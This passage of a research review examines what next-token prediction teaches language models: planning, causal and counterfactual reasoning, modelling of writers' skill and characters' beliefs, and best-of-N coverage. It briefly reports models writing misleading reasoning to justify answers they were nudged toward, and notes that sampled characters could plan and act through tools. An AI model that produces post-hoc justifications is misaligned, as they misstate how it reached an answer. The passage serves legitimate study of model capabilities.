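Star graphs are unusually hard for a next-token learner because working out part of the path doesn't improve its prediction. The numbers are random, so the model can't tell that an arm is wrong until it has traced the whole path. Text usually contains weaker clues to what comes later. A story's opening makes some endings more likely than others, and a model that notices a few of these clues predicts slightly better, so gradient descent can improve it step by step. The next-token loss should therefore teach planning best where the outcome affects nearby words and is partly predictable from what came before, as with "an accountant" and, to a lesser extent, a rhyme.

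The incentive to plan over long distances is weaker. Suppose a novelist invents a backstory to make a later resolution possible. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to write the resolution from the backstory it has already seen, but not to choose a backstory with the resolution in mind. They haven't tested this, and the clues in real novels may be enough to prevent it. But the shortcut is available, because teacher forcing always supplies the chapters that the author planned. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they must continue from their own earlier output, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

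The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's computation before its first output revealed about each later token. In text from an artificial grammar, the information faded within a few tokens. In path-finding problems, it stayed fairly high for later steps, with both next-token and multi-token training. This is only a correlation, though. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could probably predict many later tokens from a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this takes no planning.

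Models also sometimes write a whole explanation that leads to a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. *What's the plan?* cites this as evidence of implicit planning, on the grounds that the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the reasoning. But if the prompt already hints at the answer, the model can attend to the hint as it writes and need not represent a future outcome of its own. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided when the planned token already appears in the prompt.

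The clearest interventions therefore involve plans that reach between one token and about one line ahead. None of these studies identified and replaced a plan for the end of a page or chapter. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family and the open models in the two studies that looked for planning features had at most 14 billion parameters.

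## Learning cause and effect from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that neural networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations, such as the one between barometer readings and storms, whatever their exact objective. The argument holds for data that contain only records of readings and storms, but language models are also trained on text that describes what happens when people move a barometer's needle by hand.

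### Three levels of causal questions

Pearl ranks questions on three levels. Below interventions and counterfactuals he puts association, which is about what one thing indicates about another:

- Association: P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that Y is 1 in cases where X happens to be 1.
- Intervention: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y is 1 if someone sets X to 1.
- Counterfactual: an example is the probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 1, given that both were in fact 0.

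A structural causal model can be used to answer questions at every level. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. To predict the effect of setting a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. To answer a counterfactual question, one first infers the noise values from what actually happened, then reuses them in the altered model.

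Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and that they agree 80% of the time. At least two causal models fit this pattern:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| How the values arise | X is a coin toss, and Y copies it 80% of the time | Y is a coin toss, and X copies it 80% of the time |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If Y causes X, setting X by hand removes the correlation between them and leaves Y a fair coin toss. A model trained to predict X and then Y has the same minimum loss whether X causes Y or Y causes X: 1 bit for X and about 0.72 bits for Y once X is known. More data of this kind would not help the model learn what setting X does.

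Experiments can leave counterfactuals undetermined in the same way. Suppose half the patients recover in each group of a trial, with the drug and without it. If the drug does nothing, a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. But the trial would have the same results if the drug cured everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and kept everyone else from recovering. In that case, the patient would have stayed ill without it.

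Bareinboim and colleagues generalised such examples in the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that for almost all causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost all" means here that a causal model with randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of being an exception. The theorem applies when nothing else is known about the causes. Anyone who knew that X came before Y, and that nothing else affected both, could answer the question about setting X.

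### Interventions reported in text

Much of what people write is about actions and their results. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, considers what would follow if a cake made her larger or smaller, then eats it and grows. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Accounts of how a programmer tracked down a bug also report interventions, and other texts state causal claims outright.

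Next-token prediction rewards a model for distinguishing between observing a variable and setting it, as long as the text makes clear which took place. Suppose Y causes X, Y is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is observed to be 1. Suppose also that many laboratory notes record both values. To predict these notes well, a model has to give Y = 1 a probability of 0.8 when the experimenter only observed that X was 1, but 0.5 when the experimenter set X to 1, because setting X doesn't change Y.

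Text often doesn't make clear what causes what. People who take medicine are usually ill already, so stories about pills and illness could suggest that pills make people ill. Some causal claims in text are false. Writers also mention effects before causes, and a model then has to predict the cause from the effect. *CausalNTP* (2026) examines this problem with text generated from a known causal model. Ordinary next-token prediction was not enough to learn causal predictors, whether the variables were written in causal order or another order, because predictions got worse when the order differed between training and use. The paper proposes an extra objective that trains the model to give the same prediction for both orders.

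### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network can learn, from records of someone else's experiments, how to discover causes. They trained a transformer to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between episodes. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the others. It then used the results to maximize one particular variable. Training only raised the probability of the expert's actions, much as pretraining raises the probability of a writer's words.

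In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D strongly influenced E, and the network could now run its own experiments. It came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the optimal ones much more often than they matched those of simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. The network had therefore learned how to find causes, not just which causes were in its training data.

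Explanations helped when the data alone were ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When later tests separated the features, these networks generally chose objects by the feature mentioned in the explanations.

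The team also tested Chinchilla, which had only been pretrained. The model had to alter objects and see which choices succeeded to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the right object. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve cases that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

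This is direct evidence that pretraining can give a model some ability to learn from experiments. But the test was easy in other ways. Chinchilla chose from a short list of actions, the examples demonstrated the whole strategy, and the researchers had picked examples that worked well on the two familiar features.

### Counterfactual questions with no answers in the training text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte went a level higher and tested counterfactuals. They used small structural causal models with four variables, each following the same kind of equation:

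V_j = w_jj + Σ w_ij × V_i + U_j, over all i < j

Here U_j is random noise, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of variable i on variable j. Each of the ten weights can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models.

The researchers gave every causal model a four-letter name and wrote two kinds of strings about it in an artificial language. Data strings gave the values of the variables, often after an intervention had set one or two of them. Inference strings gave one or two observed values and up to two changes, followed by the mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had with those changes.

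To see what an inference string requires, suppose that V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise that averages zero. If V₁ was 2.0 and V₂ was 2.3, the noise must have been 0.3. Had V₁ been −1.0, V₂ would have been −0.7. Someone who knew only the equation would predict −1.0, because they would assume the average noise of zero.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, chosen at random, the training text included only data strings, so it never contained a counterfactual answer about them. When prompted for such answers, the transformer had an average error in the mean of 0.016, compared with 0.017 for causal models with inference strings in the training text. Always guessing the average answer would have given an error of 2.237 on the 1,000 held-out models.

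The transformer can't have memorised these answers, so it must have worked out the held-out causal models from their data strings, then applied a procedure learned from the inference strings about other models. The compression argument suggests why training might favour this solution. Specifying one of the 59,049 causal models takes only about 16 bits, whereas a table of answers needs an entry for every combination of observations and changes.

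Linear probes could read many of the weights from the activations at the last letter of a causal model's name. In the seventh layer, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 100% across weights, compared with 33% for guessing. The transformer's answers were nearly perfect, so it must have stored some of the information in a form that these probes couldn't read, or at other positions. The researchers also edited the activations in the third layer until a probe read w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0. The transformer's predictions then matched the correct answers for the altered causal model, which is good evidence that it was using this representation.

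In *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a related study on an artificial regression task, transformers inferred the noise from examples in the prompt. The study identified attention heads that carry the noise from the factual case to the counterfactual one.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte showed that next-token prediction can produce counterfactual reasoning, but their task was easier than learning from real text. Causes always ran from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so the transformer never had to infer the direction of causation for each pair, which the data on X and Y leave open. No hidden factor affected two variables at once. The transformer also trained on about 174 million inference strings with exact answers, while ordinary text contains few worked counterfactuals of that quality.

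### The causal parrots objection

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal information but argue that language models only recite it. For instance, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. A model trained on text stating that national wealth explains both can correctly answer that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates. It could do this by associating the question with that statement, without reasoning about causes. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models do this whenever they answer causal questions correctly, and conclude that the models "cannot be causal".

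They tested the models of the time on chains such as "A causes B and B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% of these questions right, and all of them when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, although the researchers suspected their questions had been in its training data. They acknowledged that proving the conjecture would require identifying where the causal facts in the training text came from, which is hardly feasible.

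The objection makes two separate claims. The first is that models get their causal facts from what others have written. This is probably true, but it isn't a flaw, since most people know that smoking causes cancer only because they have read or heard it. The second is that models can't go beyond those facts. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's results on held-out questions show that this isn't true of all next-token predictors. It could still be true of language models trained on the web, and to find out, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from memory.

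### Benchmarks for telling inference from recitation

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test whether language models can reason about cause and effect. A program picks a causal model and some probabilities, then turns them into a yes-or-no question in English at one of Pearl's levels of causal reasoning. Researchers can generate new questions that models can't have memorised. GPT-4 scored 62% in 2023, and recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

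Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores reveal little about causal reasoning, because models can learn patterns left by the program that generates the questions. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions and compared its results with those of frontier language models on CLadder and on CounterBench, another set of formal counterfactual questions. Guessing would score about 50% on either.

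| Benchmark | Random forest trained on CLadder | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 87% | over 90% for recent reasoning models |
| CounterBench | 79.1% | 48.6% to 52.2% |

Many CLadder questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. Checking that this comparison is valid requires the causal graph and the background information, but when Clarke and colleagues deleted both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Answers could also depend on irrelevant details. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

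These results show that a high CLadder score is not good evidence of formal causal reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the models learned their shortcuts from CLadder itself, which Clarke and colleagues think is likely. A model could instead guess a missing graph from everyday words such as "smoking", or from which probabilities the question supplies. The CounterBench scores also fit their explanation poorly. The random forest's surface patterns carried over to that benchmark, so language models that relied on the same patterns should have beaten chance too. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) also describes near-random results on CounterBench. Because every frontier model scored at chance while a simple classifier scored 79%, the benchmark's questions and answer key need checking as well.

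*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder's questions without changing the causal problems, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. On intervention questions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine larger models, with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average. The drop was biggest for topics on which people hold strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines. The models were evidently relying partly on familiar words.

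Yu and Zhou argue that the new names did not simply make the questions harder to read, because accuracy on association questions stayed the same. However, the small models scored only 50.8% on those questions with the original names, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The larger models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the study measures what they can do in a single step. A model that can write out its calculation may depend much less on familiar names.

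Open-ended questions avoid guessable yes-or-no answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11. Common faults included missing causal steps and drifting from the hypothetical back to the real world. The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because GPT-5.4 graded all the answers, and half of each score depended on whether an answer stated its causal links clearly rather than whether they were true.

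All the models in these tests had been through post-training, so even a convincing score would not show how much of the ability came from predicting text.

### Theorems about competent agents

Mathematicians can prove that a sufficiently competent system has causal knowledge without looking inside it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes optimal decisions however other people intervene in its environment, those decisions reveal the causes of whatever affects its success, along with their probabilities.

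The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent in the example with X and Y wins a prize for guessing Y correctly. It knows that someone will set X to 1 with probability p, and will otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8p, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when p passes 0.625. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5p, and guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.625 can therefore calculate that setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

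A nearly optimal agent must have an approximately correct causal model. When the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the possible error in its model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments that would almost never arise by chance. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true for a forecaster but not for a robot.

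Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem concerns P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer can estimate P from the agent's choices between goals, with an error of at most:

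√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds 90% as often as the best one, the limit is 0.75 for goals of two steps, which is too high to be useful. It falls to 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and to 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that reliably achieves long goals must therefore have accurate information about what its actions do. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained, so it doesn't show how the agent stores this information.

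Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about P from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if those choices are perfect. This result is about choosing actions, so it doesn't show that next-token predictors lack a world model just because their loss scores one token at a time. A system that correctly predicted what follows every action in every state would already have the world model that the theorem describes.

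Both theorems assume competence and infer a model from it, so they can't show that low loss on text produces competence. The transformers trained on New York taxi routes predicted ordinary journeys well but performed badly on detours, so they did not meet the theorems' conditions. A predictor with the lowest possible loss on paired values of X and Y would not meet them either. If it applied its prediction of 0.8 after someone had set X to 1, it would be wrong whenever Y caused X. For low loss to imply causal competence, either the training text must include enough of the relevant interventions, or the network must generalise correctly to interventions that are not in the text.

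## Modelling the people who write and the characters they describe

The person who wrote a text is one of its hidden causes. A diagnosis, a product review or a chess move depends on what somebody knew, wanted and was able to do, and the earlier text often contains clues to all three. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for inferring what kind of person is writing and, in a story, what each character knows and wants.

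### The writer as a hidden cause

Suppose half the players in a collection of chess games are experts, who find the best move 80% of the time, and half are novices, who find it 40% of the time. Before a player has moved, the chance that the first move will be the best one is 60%. If the player then finds the best move three times in a row, we can compare how likely that was for each type:

- expert: 0.8³ = 0.512
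- novice: 0.4³ = 0.064

The probability that the player is an expert is now 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064), or about 89%. The next move will be the best one with probability 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4, or about 0.76.

A predictor that ignored the player's record would still assign a probability of 0.6, and its expected loss on the fourth move would be about 0.08 bits higher. Once a player's level is clear, knowing it reduces the loss by about 0.12 bits per move on average. Skill affects every move, so this reduction is large compared with the one from the earlier inference, which affects one token in 1,000.

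The calculation applies the belief update rule to a hidden state that stays the same all game. A network could make the same forecasts by counting good and bad moves, without representing anything we would naturally call skill. But it would need to distinguish good moves from bad ones, and to predict a novice's next move it would also need information about which mistakes novices tend to make.

Opinions work similarly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that claims rutabagas are sentient and stops just before the best evidence for it. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training text.

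### Three accounts of what prediction produces

Andreas starts from a standard philosophical picture in which agents have beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. These lead to intentions, which lead to actions, including writing. Training text comes from many agents who contradict each other, so we have no reason to expect a network as a whole to have consistent beliefs. But a single document usually has one author with a fairly coherent view. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author or of people in the text, and that this representation affects what the models write next.

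Andreas demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without saying who wrote them. A linear probe could then identify the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token 98% of the time. If each token is one statement and the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, a perfect reader would do no better, because one time in 16 a type O author happens to choose five statements from the same set and looks like a type A or type B author. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

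The evidence that Andreas cites from real text is less direct. In one study, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had one neuron that predicted whether a reviewer's rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. In another, a model given an ordinary prompt truthfully answered 38% of a set of misleading questions. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed any answers. The model evidently wrote what suited the apparent author, but the experiment can't show whether it represented an author or only matched the prompt's style.

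*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares such networks to the laws of physics, and the characters in the text they generate, which it calls simulacra, to things that obey those laws. A student's failed exam shows the limits of the student, not of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up, and a different prompt may produce a better one. The essay also attributes goals to the characters rather than the network. Its "prediction orthogonality thesis" states that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the predictor's own limit. A better predictor should therefore predict unskilled people better, as well as experts.

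The essay uses the word "simulator" to compare text to a physical system. The network has learned rules for how text continues, and applying them repeatedly makes the text develop, much as the laws of physics carry a system from one moment to the next. This is compatible with many different internal mechanisms, so the word doesn't imply that the network contains a working copy of the writer's mind.

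In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person, as the murder mystery also suggests. He rejects both "imitator" and "simulator" as names for GPTs, a term that here covers any network of this kind. Someone who makes up nonsense words can write whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out which words those will be. An actress who can reproduce all your mistakes isn't necessarily as prone to mistakes as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being human, and that a network trained to do it would probably not think as humans do.

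One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that this comparison makes no sense without a standard of performance. Human brains also predict their sensory input, the commenter argued, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower argument, that systems trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He is right that this argument fails, because better predictions still lower the loss after a network passes human level. But as the star graphs showed, training may fail to produce an ability that would lower the loss. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list that gives each product of two primes before the primes, and he doesn't expect a GPT to predict the primes when they are large.

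The three accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. *Simulators* also argues that a network could surpass everyone it predicts. The accounts mainly cover different subjects. Andreas describes what the network represents, janus describes whose goals and mistakes appear in the text, and Yudkowsky describes what the loss rewards. They do disagree about how prediction works. Yudkowsky doubts that a network first learns to act like any human and then easily picks the right one, because he thinks working out exactly who is speaking is the harder part. Andreas's claims are the easiest to test, since researchers can look for the representations and change them.

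### Player skill in a chess transformer

Karvonen (2024) reports the clearest test in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained transformers with 25 million and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million chess games that people had played online. The networks received only the text of the moves, without the rules or the players' ratings. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

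Karvonen then used probes to look for the skill of the player with the white pieces, measured by Elo rating. Between moves 25 and 35, a probe on the larger network distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights, so some of the information is easy to extract from the moves without training the network. The gap between the two figures is evidence that training made skill easier to extract. Players rated between 1,550 and 2,050 would have been harder to classify.

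To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other to get a skill vector. He derived a similar vector from the probe. He then added a skill vector to the networks' activations, or subtracted it, while they played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In some games the first 20 moves were random. The table shows the percentage of games the networks won.

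| Network and start of game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The fall in the last column is weak evidence by itself. The network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, but many kinds of damage would make it play worse. The improvement after random moves is much stronger evidence. The larger network won 2.6 times as many games with the vector added, so it must have been able to play better than it did without the vector. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like weak play, so the network predicted more of it. The example with experts and novices would lead us to expect this.

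The vector may contain more than skill, because strong and weak players also choose different openings and reach different kinds of position, and the average difference between their games includes those differences too. Even so, this experiment meets most of the definition of agent modelling used here. The network represented something close to what the player could do, and changing the representation changed the moves. It learned this from next-token prediction alone.

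### Outplaying the players in the training data

A network that has seen only weak chess players can still play better than they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on online chess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The networks limited to players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. A third, with a limit of 1,500, did not surpass its players.

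The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks moves from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network gives it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose players find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network that has learned these frequencies exactly plays the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always near zero. A low temperature works like a vote among the players, which the right move wins because their mistakes are split among several other moves.

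Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for the network to outscore the best player in their simplified setting, where every player is equally likely to face every position. The ideal network predicts the average of all the players' choices, so without low temperature its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. They also prove that a single player who sometimes moves at random is enough for low temperature to help. In their experiments, most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where a weak player might make a serious blunder.

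The researchers say the third network failed because its data lacked variety. The network may also have been too small to play much above a rating of 1,500. Karvonen's larger network was the same size as this one, and he describes it as weaker than the average player in its training data, who was rated 1,690.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources:

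- Denoising cancels out different people's mistakes, as in the chess experiment.
- Selection follows the people who know most about each subject.
- Generalisation combines facts that no single person knew together.

They tested these by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

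Selection can work even without low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each of them gets half of a mixed test right. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that reproduces the text faithfully is right 90% of the time in both. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues express the condition as:

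average of (a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share) > 0

The average is over test questions, and the condition holds when the better-informed expert also tends to write more on the subject.

These results show that a predictor can outperform the people who supplied its data, but they provide little evidence about whether networks model those people. A network can take a majority vote without representing who cast each vote, and it can use the subject of a question to find the lawyer's usual answers without representing a lawyer. The chess results in the two studies are also compatible, because a network can represent a player's skill and still, at low temperature, avoid the varied mistakes that players at that level make.

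### False-belief tests

To predict a story, a model must track the characters as well as the writer, and a character may believe something that the reader knows is false. Psychologists test whether children can track such false beliefs with stories such as one in which Ben moves Anna's keys from a drawer to a shelf while she is away.

Passing the standard version proves little about a language model, because psychology texts often include such stories with their answers. A model could also pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they left them. Tomer Ullman's 2023 paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* reported that small changes to such stories made models fail. (Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think "theory of mind".) In Anna's story, for example, Ben could phone her and tell her about the shelf, which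 would change the right answer but leave most of the words the same.

A year later, Street and colleagues reported that language models had reached adult human performance on higher-order tasks, which concern beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Anna believes. This is compatible with Ullman's result because the researchers used different tests, and a model can succeed on complicated stories of a familiar kind but fail on a simple one with an unusual detail. Both papers are too old to show how well current models do.

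If a model fails after a small change to the story, that is good evidence that it relied on the story's usual form in that case, but weaker evidence that it can't represent beliefs at all. *Think Twice*, another paper on these tests, reports that perspective-taking improves language models' performance, so models may get some answers wrong because they don't use an ability they have.

The paired stories suggested earlier differ only in what Anna knows, and a model should get credit for a pair only when it answers both stories correctly. A model that always answers "in the drawer" would get every standard story right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses between two places would get about a quarter of the pairs right. Researchers would also have to write new stories and test base models.

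### Beliefs inside the network

Andreas cites a study of two pretrained models that processed text adventures and descriptions of laboratory experiments. Probes could recover facts from the activations, such as whether a beaker was full or empty, and editing the activations to change these facts changed the actions the models wrote. When an edit changed a beaker to empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this as a representation of belief. But unless the narrator and a character disagree about the beaker, the activations could represent the beaker's actual state rather than a belief about it.

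Two later studies looked inside language models for representations of particular agents' beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) found some that a linear probe can read. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) explains how a model tracks beliefs through what the paper calls lookbacks. Both studies changed the representations as well as reading them. This is better evidence of agent modelling than correct answers alone, because a model that only recognised the form of a familiar story would have no separate record of a character's belief to change. But the studies can't show that the same representations work in long novels, where characters lie, forget and misunderstand each other.

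*Beliefs in feedback* uses much simpler agents, for which researchers can calculate the right beliefs exactly. Each agent is a small machine that receives a symbol, updates a hidden memory and sends out another symbol. Two agents take turns responding to each other, and a transformer learns to predict their exchange. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about each agent's memory from the transformer's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. The beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the activations.

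The researchers then replaced the beliefs about one agent with those from a different exchange and left those about the other agent unchanged. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new beliefs implied. The method did not work on every process they tried.

As with independent processes, a model needs far fewer dimensions if it tracks each agent separately. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle, as in the children's game of telephone. With five agents, tracking every combination of their states could take 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while tracking each agent separately takes at most 40. With three or more agents, the model's activations varied along almost exactly as many dimensions as separate tracking would need.

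This saving can disappear when the text leaves out what one of the agents does. An ideal predictor of one pair of agents needed 8 dimensions when it was given both agents' symbols, but about 22 when it was given only one agent's. The networks' activations also spread over more dimensions in the second case. Ordinary stories leave out most of what people say and do, so keeping characters separate may be much harder for a network in stories than in these experiments.

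"Belief" also means something different here than in Anna's story. The network's beliefs are probabilities about an agent's memory, and the agents have no beliefs about where anything is. To predict Anna, a network would need to represent her memory of the keys as part of her hidden state, along with the fact that the memory is wrong. The theory allows for this, but the experiment doesn't test it.

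*Beliefs in feedback* also proves that any joint process can be described as two agents responding to each other. The two halves of a weather record could count as agents in this sense. Finding that a network splits a process into interacting parts therefore does not by itself show that it has recognised people, or anything else with goals.

### Modelling an agent and being one

A network that predicts a chess player's moves need not be trying to win. After random moves, Karvonen's larger network played well below the level it reached with the skill vector added. A player who wanted to win would have used that ability from the start. The network's behaviour makes more sense if it was predicting how players who had made such moves would continue. Similarly, in the artificial encyclopedia, the network wrote as a type A author in one article and a type B author in the next, so it had no consistent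 beliefs of its own.

*Simulators* argues that pretraining gives a network no incentive to make text easier to predict. An agent that wanted to predict text well would have reasons to do this, for instance by steering a story towards a dull ending. But with teacher forcing, the network can't lower its loss by influencing what comes next. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't prove that a trained network has no goals, and the essay assumes that training produces the kind of predictor that the loss rewards.

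The characters can still cause harm. A program that repeatedly samples from the network can produce text in which a character makes plans and carries them out over many steps. If the program also sends emails or runs code, its actions have the same consequences whether we attribute the goal to the character or to the network. The network itself may also need to do some planning to write such a character well, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when writing rhymes.

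The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that language models can model agents than that they are agents themselves. None of the experiments found a goal that stays the same from one prompt to the next. It is unclear, though, how much of the larger models' ability to represent characters' beliefs comes from pretraining.

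## What pretraining supplies and what reinforcement learning adds

Most models that plan and reason well now go through extensive post-training, much of it reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns from its own answers, so training can reward a correct answer only if the model writes one. A base model that finds the right answer once in 100 attempts gives reinforcement learning far more correct answers to reward than one that finds it once in a billion. How much of the final ability comes from next-token prediction therefore depends partly on how often the base model succeeds.

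### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use a model's occasional successes is best-of-N sampling. A program draws N answers from the model, scores each one with some test, and keeps the best. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

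Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that governs how many samples a model needs. Let P(y | x) be the true probability of answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the model's. The coverage profile is:

Cov_N = probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from P

The profile measures failures, so lower is better. If every question has one right answer and the true distribution always gives it, Cov_1000 is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,000 or less. On the other questions, a few thousand samples from the model will almost certainly include the right answer.

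Chen, Huang and colleagues prove this more generally. If Cov_M is at most a half and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), then best-of-N sampling falls short of the true distribution's success rate by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 9,200 samples. If Cov_1000 is 0.05, the shortfall is at most six percentage points.

They also prove a converse, that for every model there is some test on which best-of-N sampling falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. In this test, the only correct answers are those to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of their true probability. N samples from the model find a correct answer at most half as often as a single sample from the true distribution. This is a worst case, and a model with poor coverage could still do well on the tests developers care about.

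### From loss to coverage

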